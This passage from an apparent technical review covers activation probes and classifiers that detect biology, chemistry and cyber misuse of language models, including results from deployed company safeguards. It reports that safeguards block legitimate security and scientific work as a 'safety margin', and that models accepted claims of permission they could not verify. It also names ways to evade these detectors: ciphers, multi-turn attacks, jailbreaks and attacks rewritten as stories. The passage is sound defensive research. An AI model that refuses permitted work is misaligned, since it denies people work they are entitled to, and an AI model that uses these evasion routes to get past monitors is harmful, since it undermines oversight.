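The general probe in these tests had little chance to learn the difference between misuse and legitimate work, because all its benign training examples were everyday instructions. A domain probe trained with the same benign set would have a similar weakness. Probes built only for biology make keyword-driven errors, and those built only for security raise false alarms on benign requests. The failure may therefore come from the training data rather than from using one probe for every field.

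Schwarz's classifiers trained on matched pairs support this explanation. Each was a general probe, with one classifier covering all ten categories, and it still separated the two groups well. If every category had needed its own direction, a single linear classifier would have separated the groups poorly.

A general probe can also improve without seeing any of the pairs. Schwarz fitted several more probes on 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The best of these used a whitened mean difference, whose direction is

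w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_benign)

where the μ terms are average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which requests with the same label vary a lot. Suppose that topic differs by 4 between the two groups, with a variance of 16 within each, and that intent differs by 1, with a variance of 0.25. The ordinary mean-difference direction is (4, 1), which mostly measures topic. The whitened direction is (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4), which mostly measures intent. On matched pairs, where the topic no longer differs, the first would have an AUROC of about 0.52 and the second about 0.90, assuming that topic and intent vary independently and follow normal distributions.

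The whitened probes had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set and ranked every pair correctly. A related method, which estimates the covariance from the examples nearest to each request, had AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.964. With thresholds set on other requests from the same collection, the two methods caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of legitimate ones. On the remaining sets, they caught 56% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%.

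This is a large improvement for a single probe, but the false alarms are still hard to predict. On 479 benign requests from the collection itself, each probe raised one false alarm, an FPR of 0.2%. On the legitimate requests in the main set, the FPR was at least sixty times higher. So even a broad benign set can leave out requests from the people a general probe is most likely to flag by mistake.

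The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the new probes used a different prompt format and averaged the activations instead of taking their maximum. Schwarz chose the two methods for the threshold test after seeing that they ranked the pairs well. Another method fitted on the same collection had AUROCs of only 0.79 to 0.91, so broader data was not enough without a suitable fitting method.

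Developers can produce matched examples on a much larger scale. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a general-harm dataset of about 520,000 pairs from 31 public collections of harmful requests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote each request as a real person might type it, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, it paired a request about printing passable "twenty pound notes" with one about "stage money notes". The median pair differs by seven words.

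Even so, some words still indicated which side of a pair was harmful. "Never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than only on the harmless side. Wu and Wei tracked such words while the pairs were being written, so that later pairs could use them on the other side, and then edited many of the finished pairs. This reduced the imbalance for "never" to 7,377. The problem is worse in public datasets. On 14 of them, a classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

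Matched data of this kind may also require many more labels. Wu and Wei trained probes on six datasets and measured their error, E, defined as 1 − AUROC. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels, they fitted

E = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + D√N), with F = A·N^(−α)

F is the lowest error the probe can reach with unlimited labels. For one type of probe separating true statements from false ones in the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. With seven billion parameters, the AUROC would be about 0.55 with 200 labels and about 0.90 with 100,000. A law of the same form, with different constants, also fitted the general-harm data. Simpler probes that read only the last token needed fewer labels to approach their best result.

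By comparison, Schwarz's classifiers separated the matched pairs almost perfectly after training on about 112 requests. The tasks differ, but this also suggests that those pairs were fairly easy for a classifier trained on similar ones. Wu and Wei's pairs should be a harder test of whether one probe can recognize many kinds of harm. They don't settle the choice between one general probe and separate probes, because the dataset isn't divided into biology, chemistry and cyber. Many of the harmless requests also involve everyday alternatives such as stage money, rather than professional work in a dangerous field.

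The kind of benign training example matters as well as the number. The training data for Tsatsos's probes included harmless questions with alarming words, yet the probes still flagged many safe but harmful-sounding prompts from another benchmark. A general probe would probably need examples of realistic benign work from every field it covers. A developer who had collected those examples could also use them to train domain probes, so the general design would save less labour than it seems to.

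A researcher could separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the number of probes by training both designs twice on the same harmful requests, once with everyday benign prompts and once with legitimate work from each field. If the general probe did worse than the domain probes in the first case but matched them in the second, the data would explain the difference. If it still did worse in the second case at the same total false positive rate, the fields would need different directions or thresholds.

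A single linear probe could apply different rules to different fields if the activations represented the relevant facts, so different rules do not by themselves require separate probes. For example, Martin and Roger's cyber policy allows exceptions when the user has permission, but their chemical policy does not. A probe for both policies might add 1 point for an attack without permission and 2 for producing a Schedule 1 chemical, then flag any request that scores above 0.5. An authorized penetration test would score 0 and pass, while a request to make a nerve agent would score 2 whatever reason the user gave. The training set would need chemical requests that give good reasons but are still labelled harmful. Otherwise, the probe could learn from the cyber examples to lower the score for a good reason in every field.

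Neither design can verify a user's claims. An attacker can write that a penetration test is authorized, and the activations might then look much like those for an honest request. Schwarz suggests that systems also use authenticated evidence of the user's identity and permissions, which a probe can't get from the text.

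## Probes trained for biology, chemistry or cyber

Two groups have published detailed results for probes that each cover one field of misuse. One group, He and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained separate probes for biology and chemistry, and a third for high-stakes conversations of any kind. The other, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, trained probes for cyber misuse. Their results show how a developer can adapt a probe to its field and how often such a probe still flags legitimate work. Neither group published a comparison of a domain probe and a general probe on the same test.

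### Data for biology, chemistry and high-stakes probes

He and colleagues trained one probe per field on each of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B) and tested each probe on data from its own field.

| Field | Training data | Harmful test data | Benign test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attacks that split up a harmful request or disguise the answer | 7,000 attacks; policy-breaking conversations from Bio-Conv | 11,000 everyday chats; permitted conversations from Bio-Conv |
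| Chemistry | Synthetic harmful and legitimate requests, written by a version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained only to be helpful | 895 attacks by people trying to get past safeguards | 4,101 chats, exam questions and research tasks |
| High-stakes | 9,908 synthetic examples | High-stakes half of six test sets | Low-stakes half of the same six sets (6,461 examples in all) |

Bio-Conv is an in-house collection of conversations about biology. The everyday chats come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

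The high-stakes data came from McKenzie and colleagues. Their labels cover worried patients as well as attackers, so this probe is only a rough substitute for a general harm probe. Two of the six test sets are medical.

### Scores in each field

The main measure is log-space AUROC, the low-FPR version of AUROC that Martin and Roger also used. It averages the TPR, giving each tenfold step in FPR equal weight:

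S = (1 / ln 100) · ∫ TPR(f) · df/f, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

A probe that catches 60% of misuse at every FPR below 1%, and 90% at every FPR between 1% and 10%, scores 75%. Random guessing scores about 2%, so these figures are on a different scale from ordinary AUROC.

The table gives the scores for SC-TopK, the probe that He and colleagues designed. It reads activations from every layer and averages them over windows of 16 tokens, then combines the eight highest-scoring windows.

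| Test data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: attacks against everyday chats | 96.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| Biology: Bio-Conv | 68.3% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Biology, average | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |
| Chemistry, average of seven benign sets | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| High-stakes, average of six test sets | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.9% |

Ordinary AUROC would have hidden most of these differences, since it was between 95.6% and 98.7% for every field and model.

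He and colleagues give Llama's chemistry score as 76.33% in their text but 81.68% in their tables. The tables are consistent with each other, since the seven separate scores for Llama average 81.68%. For Qwen3, they report that SC-TopK improved on an earlier design in chemistry by 7.9 points in the text but 2.8 points in the tables. The text may describe an earlier run.

The biology probes scored 13 to 17 points higher than the high-stakes probes, but specialization may not be the reason, because the choice of test made a larger difference. The same biology probes, on the same model, scored 21 to 28 points higher at telling attacks from everyday chats than at telling forbidden conversations about biology from permitted ones.

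The chemistry tests all used the same harmful exchanges, so any difference between a model's scores must come from the benign ones. On Llama, the score was 99.9% against exam questions from MMLU (a common test of academic knowledge), 87.6% against random chats on other subjects, and 68.0% against real users' harmless chemistry questions. Scores on Qwen3 and Gemma were also 12 to 17 points lower against users' chemistry questions than against random chats. These chemistry questions are probably the closest to the legitimate traffic that a chemistry probe has to let through.

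The lowest Llama score in chemistry, 62.3%, came from a set of 50 benign prompts about generating molecules. One false alarm in a set this size puts the FPR at 2%. The range from 0.1% to 2% takes up 65% of the logarithmic scale, so about two thirds of this score depends on the benign prompt with the highest probe score. Without that set, the chemistry averages rise to between 81% and 85%, about the same as those for biology.

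### Alarming words in harmless requests

Even a probe built for one field can react to vocabulary instead of intent. He and colleagues built a test for this by pairing 64 words strongly associated with biological weapons with 12 harmless settings, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors. A language model wrote a request for each combination, and another rated how suspicious it looked. The researchers kept the 448 requests with the lowest possible rating.

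All the probes ranked requests less accurately on this test than on the main biology data. A fine-tuned language model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the problem isn't specific to probes. Most of the probes also misclassified questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease, as requests about real pathogens.

Earlier probes made such errors even though their training data included a lot of benign biology. He et al. therefore attribute the errors to both the data and the way probes combine token scores. With the same biology data, SC-TopK, which combines the scores differently, scored 14 to 20 points higher than the sliding-window probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That difference is about as large as the gap between the biology and high-stakes probes.

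SC-TopK gives equal weight to the eight highest-scoring windows, while the earlier probe gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring ones. SC-TopK also adds a penalty during training when a benign exchange has suspicious windows with very uneven scores. The penalty contributed 2 to 3 points in biology and less than 1 in chemistry, so most of the gain came from the averaging.

He and colleagues say that one alarming word can't decide the result because eight windows have to agree. But their formula starts a new window at every token, so a single word falls inside 16 overlapping windows. If one token scores 16 and all the others score 0, those 16 windows each average 1, and the mean of the top eight is also 1, the same as the maximum. The measured gain is large, but at least part of it must come from something else, perhaps from how the averaging changes what the probe learns.

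### Other languages, ciphers and larger models

The biology probe did well on requests in languages it had not trained on. When trained only on English, SC-TopK on Llama had an ordinary AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, compared with 99.74% when trained on the same number of examples in many languages. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, and the researchers did not report results at low FPRs.

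He and colleagues also tested requests written in five simple ciphers, such as one that swaps neighbouring letters. On the original Llama, the biology probe's AUROC was 61% to 64%, presumably because the model could not read the text. They then fine-tuned Llama to read each cipher and attached the original probe without retraining it. Its AUROC rose to between 97% and 99%, compared with 99.9% on plain text.

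Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning rotates a model's harm direction, but they did not test whether probes trained before the fine-tuning still worked afterwards. Here, an earlier probe did keep working. However, this fine-tuning used ordinary conversations to teach Llama an encoding, so it might have disturbed the harm direction less than training on harmful answers would. An AUROC also can't show whether the probe's original threshold was still suitable.

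Chemistry scores were somewhat better with larger models. SC-TopK's log-space AUROC rose from 76.2% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 79.0% on the 14-billion-parameter model and 80.5% on the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Probes compared with fine-tuned classifiers

A developer could instead train a language model to judge each conversation. He et al. fine-tuned one for each field using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On Llama, LoRA added about 90 million parameters, 344 times as many as in the probe.

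| Field | SC-TopK probe on Llama | Fine-tuned Llama classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Chemistry | 81.7% (76.3% in the text) | 66.4% |
| High-stakes | 66.5% | 74.0% |

The probe matched the classifier in biology and beat it in chemistry by 10 or 15 points, depending on which chemistry figure is right. The classifier did better on high-stakes conversations. He et al. don't break down the classifier's chemistry score by benign set, so the small set of 50 prompts may have affected that score too.

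Of the three categories, the probe did worst on high-stakes conversations and the classifier did worst on chemistry. If broad categories were simply harder to detect than narrow ones, both detectors should have done worst on the high-stakes data.

### Which activations suit each field

Most of the probes in earlier sections read the residual stream. Each layer first adds the output of attention to this stream, then the output of a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A probe can also read either output before it is added.

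He and colleagues compared all three sources. The table shows the best source for each field and model, with its lead over the residual stream in log-space AUROC.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, by 1.5 points | MLP, by 12.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP, by 3.6 points | MLP, by 6.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attention, by 2.4 points | MLP, by 10.9 points |

In chemistry, the MLP outputs also beat the attention outputs by up to 9.8 points. In biology, the differences were smaller, and on Qwen3 the MLP outputs led by only 0.6 points.

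Separate probes could each read whichever outputs suit their field. A general probe that read only attention outputs might lose several points in chemistry, but it could read both outputs instead. That would double its weights and still leave it tiny compared with the model. The finding is therefore a reason to choose a general probe's inputs carefully, and only a weak argument for separate probes.

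The difference may come from the training data rather than the fields. The biology probes were trained on attacks that scatter or disguise a harmful request, while the chemistry probes were trained on single synthetic questions. Attention outputs might suit the attacks because attention combines information from different tokens. A researcher could test this by training a chemistry probe on the same kinds of attack. The published comparison also uses the test sets, so if the researchers chose their activations from those results, their main scores are slightly too high.

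### A cyber probe trained on expert labels

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google serves to the public. Besides the 1,928 expert-labelled attacks, the training set contained 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The benign look-alikes that specialists collected include requests to check code for vulnerabilities and questions from learners on security training sites. The researchers say they trained on these too, but they don't list them separately in their count of training examples.

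Each probe's score was a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security requests 2. These weights reflect a judgment that a service can occasionally block a security professional but should almost never block ordinary users.

According to their list of datasets, the validation data contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the quantity to minimize when setting the threshold was

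(50 × FPR on ordinary traffic + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile here only if each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the share of attacks caught by at least ten percentage points. The formula doesn't include benign security requests. If the list is right, their weight of 2 affected the comparison between finished probes but not the threshold.

The probe that the researchers selected works in three steps:

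1. A small neural network transforms the activations of each token, taken from the middle layer of the model.
2. Ten attention heads compute weighted averages of the token scores within windows of ten tokens. The weights are learned, so some tokens count for more than others.
3. The window with the highest result determines the score of the whole prompt.

The table compares its errors with those of a linear probe that averages over all tokens and with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to detect cyber misuse.

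| Test data | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Security requests | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
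| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash and flagged fewer than half as many benign security requests. The percentages are consistent with the probe flagging 10 of 149 benign requests and Gemini flagging 21. With numbers this small, the probe's true rate of flagging benign requests could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

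The cyber probe was almost ten times as likely to flag a benign security request as an ordinary coding request, even though its developers had specialists collect benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Schwarz's first general probes did far worse on legitimate requests. The improved versions, trained on broader data, flagged 5% to 26% of them, depending on the set, and the cyber probe's 6.71% falls within that range. The prompts and models differ too much to show which design would do better on the same requests.

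If 100 in a million exchanges are misuse, as assumed earlier, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms for about 91 attacks caught, so roughly one flag in 80 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested the probe as the first stage of a cascade.

Attacks spread over several turns or rewritten as stories were much harder to catch. The selected probe missed 42% of the stories, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written by working each short attack naturally into a narrative. Training for a single field evidently did not make the probe robust to changes in the form of a request.

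### Carrying a cyber design over to other fields

Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to transfer to other kinds of misuse, but they did not test this on biology, chemistry or any other kind, and they leave it to future research.

Their appendix applies the same probe designs to other tasks using the open model Gemma 2 9B, including recognizing true statements, making moral judgments and sorting news by topic. The researchers trained a new probe for each task and tested it on data of the same kind, so the results show whether a design can learn another task, but not whether a cyber probe would detect anything else.

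The ranking of probe designs also differed between the appendix and the cyber data. A standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole text, had the highest median AUROC in the appendix, at 0.983, but it missed 88% of cyber attacks hidden in very long prompts. The appendix had no such shift between training and test data, so its results couldn't show this weakness. Linear probes did badly in both, and the researchers suspect that the training settings in the appendix were tuned for much larger probes. The linear results for cyber might be too pessimistic for the same reason.

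He et al. provide a more relevant test because they rebuilt the selected cyber design and trained it on their biology data. On Llama, the rebuilt probe's log-space AUROC for distinguishing attacks from everyday chats was 93.4%, close to SC-TopK's 96.0%. On Bio-Conv, it was 19.6%, compared with 68.3% for SC-TopK. The rebuilt probe did better on Gemma but still trailed SC-TopK in biology overall.

Differences in the traffic may explain this. The very long prompts in the cyber tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code containing a short attack. A probe that takes the maximum score can find the attack, while one that averages over all tokens will miss it. Technical terms appear throughout a conversation about biology, and a falsely high score on any of them can make the maximum wrong. If so, the best way to combine token scores depends on the length and vocabulary of the conversations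 and only indirectly on the field. A biology probe for very long documents might need a design closer to the cyber one. There is no corresponding test of SC-TopK on cyber misuse.

### Why domain and high-stakes scores are hard to compare

He and colleagues tested each probe only on its own field, so their results don't show that narrow probes work better than broad ones. The high-stakes probe scored 66.5% at finding high-stakes conversations, which doesn't measure how well it would find requests for biological weapons. In the train-by-test matrix described earlier, the two studies fill only the cells where a domain probe is tested on its own field, and they use different models and measures.

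Besides having looser definitions, the high-stakes data had much shorter exchanges, averaging about 300 tokens compared with about 3,000 for biology and chemistry. Length alone can raise or lower a score, depending on the probe. For example, if a probe averages token scores over the whole exchange, a harmful 30-token passage that raises the score of each of its tokens by 10 adds 1 point to the average for a 300-token exchange but only 0.1 for a 3,000-token exchange.

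The published scores show an effect in this direction. For a probe that averages over all tokens, He and colleagues' scores for each test set work out to 67% to 71% on high-stakes conversations and 49% to 56% on chemistry. The broad category was easier than the narrow one on all three models, the reverse of the result for SC-TopK. A developer who looked only at the averaging probe could have concluded that specialization hurts performance.

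Scores also varied far more across the high-stakes tests than across the fields. On Llama, SC-TopK scored 91% on one of the medical sets and 25% on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Those prompts probably resemble misuse more than medical conversations do, but the task was to separate the high-stakes prompts from the low-stakes ones, and even the low-stakes ones may look suspicious.

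He and colleagues already had biology, chemistry and high-stakes probes for the same three models, so they could have run each probe on the other fields' test sets without any new training. Training one probe on the biology and chemistry data together would have tested the general design better, because both datasets use expert definitions and contain long exchanges.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether broad training data improves a probe for a narrower setting. They took probes trained on their synthetic high-stakes data and trained them further on a few examples from the datasets used for testing, such as medical notes. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. Probes trained on both kinds of data did better than probes trained only on examples from the target setting. The advantage shrank as the number of those examples grew, but it was still present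 at 256. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test any field of misuse, but a team with only a few dozen labelled chemistry conversations might get a better probe by adding them to a broad training set than by training on them alone.

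## What AI companies have deployed

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run misuse detectors on models they serve to the public. Their choices are worth examining because these companies can try designs on real traffic, which most researchers cannot. The detectors they have described in detail each cover one field or a few related ones.

| Company and detector | What it reads | What it covers | What happens when it fires |
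|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Activations, then text | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The system refuses |
| Anthropic, six probes for Claude Opus 4.6 | Activations | Cyber misuse | Staff can investigate; blocking may follow |
| Anthropic, classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 | Activations, then text | Cyber misuse | The system blocks the request, and an older model usually answers it |
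| Google, probes for Gemini | Activations | Cyber misuse | An unspecified mitigation |
| OpenAI, biology monitor | Unspecified | Biology | A more expensive classifier checks the content |
| OpenAI, classifiers since GPT-5.6 | Activations | Cyber misuse | The safeguards can slow, pause or stop the work |

### One probe for four kinds of weapon

Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a single probe for all CBRN weapons. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on synthetic conversations generated from a written policy on these weapons. In the final system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while that model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

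final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe still influences the decision after it passes an exchange to the text classifier. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. In tests on jailbreaks, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers were with each other.

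This probe is narrower than one for all harm but broader than the separate biology and chemistry probes that He and colleagues trained. It uses one direction and one threshold for four fields. Anthropic evidently considered that good enough for a public model, which suggests that biology and chemistry can share a probe. But Cunningham and colleagues don't break down their results by field, so the totals could hide a weakness in any of the four. They also found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifier did.

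### Refusal rates on real traffic

Among these disclosures, only Cunningham and colleagues report absolute rates from real traffic. They ran the final system in shadow mode during December 2025, scoring users' exchanges without changing the answers. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated exchanges. The table compares this system with three earlier ones, all for CBRN weapons.

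| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The probe's main benefit was that it saved compute. The final system used an eighth as much compute as the cascade before it but refused slightly more traffic, at 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, but all three systems without probes were already far below 0.38%. The systems also guarded different models, so small differences between their refusal rates may reflect differences in traffic.

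A refusal rate differs from a false-positive rate (FPR) because it also counts correct refusals. A 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were misuse, as assumed earlier, and the system refused them all, the other 400 refusals would be false positives, an FPR of about 0.04%. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the FPR would be only about 0.05%.

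The system could still refuse scientists far more often than that average. Suppose that 5,000 of the million exchanges were legitimate work in biology or chemistry, and that all 400 false alarms were among them. The system would then refuse 8% of that work. Cunningham and colleagues do not give a refusal rate for scientific users.

Thresholds also performed differently on real traffic than on public data. For the first two systems in the table, the researchers set thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat's conversations. On production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Gao's thresholds instead produced more false alarms than intended, so a developer can't correct for the problem with a fixed adjustment.

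None of the companies' disclosures gives a true-positive rate for real traffic, which would require knowing how much misuse the detectors missed. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The attackers found one such jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest one. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so an improvement is plausible but the evidence for it is weak.

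### From tracking cyber misuse to blocking it

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced six probes to track different forms of potential cyber misuse. It released them with Claude Opus 4.6, a model much better than its predecessors at finding serious software flaws. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who announced the probes for Anthropic, wrote that the probes read activations as the model generates a response and help staff identify misuse. They added that Anthropic might start blocking malicious traffic in real time.

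Six probes for one field is a finer division than one probe per field. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list what each of them detects, but a later model gives an example of how a company might divide cyber misuse. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the probes for that model monitored three categories:

- prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms
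- high-risk uses with some legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw
- uses that are often legitimate, such as looking for flaws

Anthropic's response to a flagged exchange depended on who could use the model. Only vetted partners had access to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not block exchanges that its probes flagged. Claude Opus 4.7 had a wider release, and the technology site AllThings.How reports that the model's safeguards blocked prohibited and high-risk cyber requests in real time.

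By September 2026, Anthropic was using a cascade for cyber misuse as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cyber. A separate language model then decides whether to block the conversation, using the probe's result as one input. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles the blocked request. Anthropic trained the system on harmful cyber exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming tools. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

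It's unclear whether the first stage detects harm or just the subject of cybersecurity. Anthropic's training data suggests that it detects harm, but the company's description of the flagged traffic suggests that it detects the subject. A filter for a subject has to be specific to that subject, even if one direction could detect harm in every field. So if the first stage detects only the subject, its deployment isn't evidence that detecting harm requires separate probes.

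Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every request in Anthropic's own collection of harmful cyber requests. A very strict system could do the same by blocking a lot of legitimate work, so Anthropic also tested the classifiers on requests to find software flaws. It sampled these requests from traffic flagged by its linear probes and had a language model grade them. Fable 5.1 blocked a smaller share of the defensive requests than Fable 5 had. Because the probes selected the traffic, the test excludes any misuse they missed.

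Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to *Claude Opus 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, its classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. Without a starting rate, we can't tell whether this was a fall from 10% of requests to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.015%. The drop also can't be attributed to a better detector alone, because Anthropic had changed the rules to allow more work with source code.

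### Google's and OpenAI's detectors

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that read the user's prompt, leaving probes that read the model's answers for future work. Their benign data combines some real user prompts, with personal information removed, with synthetic prompts and test questions. Their 0.7% false-positive rate on ordinary requests is therefore an offline result, not a rate for Gemini's live traffic.

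OpenAI's biology monitor begins with a classifier that checks only whether content is about biology. A more compute-intensive classifier then examines the biology content. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 description of the first stage as "a fast, topical classifier" and contrast it with their own probe, which checks for jailbreak attempts from the start. OpenAI's phrase leaves unclear whether the first stage reads text or activations, but it isn't an example of a biology harm probe because it detects only the topic.

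OpenAI clearly does use activations to detect cyber misuse. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, the model before GPT-6 Astra, but gives no flag rate or error rate for them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this gain to training the model to refuse, so it is little evidence of how well the classifiers work.

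### Friction for legitimate work and verified access

When Anthropic launched its cyber probes, Carlini and colleagues predicted that real-time blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". The company's later rules for Claude Fable 5 show where that friction falls. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and stealing data. The classifiers should block all of these.
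- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and developing exploits. The classifiers should block these too, although security professionals do such work every day, because Anthropic has no reliable way to tell who has permission.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, analyzing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Any blocks here are likely to be false positives.

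Anthropic accepts the blocks in the last two categories as part of a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which has the same effect as a low threshold on a probe. The company set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An engineer's request to analyze a malicious program after a break-in belongs to the benign category but may still get blocked.

Anthropic has since relaxed one rule so that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code for any user. They can't do this for compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Opus 5 still can't be used for penetration testing or writing exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5.

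OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants. It warns that the safeguards may interrupt long tasks by AI agents, as well as work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Neither company reports what share of legitimate security work its detectors stop.

Both companies give approved users wider access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals broader use of Opus 5, and the company plans to add Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program already relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI is initially limiting Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and will later give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

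These programmes supply the kind of evidence about identity and permission that Schwarz recommends. The model is a poor substitute for these checks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it could not verify.

### Reasons to deploy domain detectors

If general probes worked much better than domain probes, at least one of these companies would probably have adopted one, so their choices are some evidence for domain probes. But the companies also have other reasons to separate the fields, which don't depend on how well each kind of probe generalizes.

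One reason to use separate detectors is that models become dangerous in different fields at different times, and a company can tighten safeguards in one field without affecting another. OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025, when its models were nearing a capability threshold in that field, and later took the same approach for cyber. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's summaries of recent models (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards that also restrict some research with both good and harmful uses, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the narrower protections of Opus 5.

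Some of the rules also don't carry over from one field to another. Anthropic's distinction between source code and compiled programs applies only to software. Another of its rules for Fable 5 blocks searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, so a request that is blocked now could become acceptable once those models improve. A general probe could learn such rules from labelled examples, but a team that changed one rule would have to check that the probe still worked in every other field.

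Access programmes add a practical reason for separate probes. Suppose a company wants to let a vaccine laboratory ask about pathogens but not write malware. If its only detector is a general probe with a single score, raising the laboratory's threshold would loosen both restrictions. The company would need a second detector to identify the field, which would remove much of the simplicity of the general design.

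Anthropic also measures its defences by domain. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, it identifies the most worrying jailbreaks as those that get detailed answers to most questions "within a domain". A team that does this will tend to collect attacks and train detectors by domain too. All these reasons would still apply if a general probe ranked harmful requests as accurately as a domain probe.

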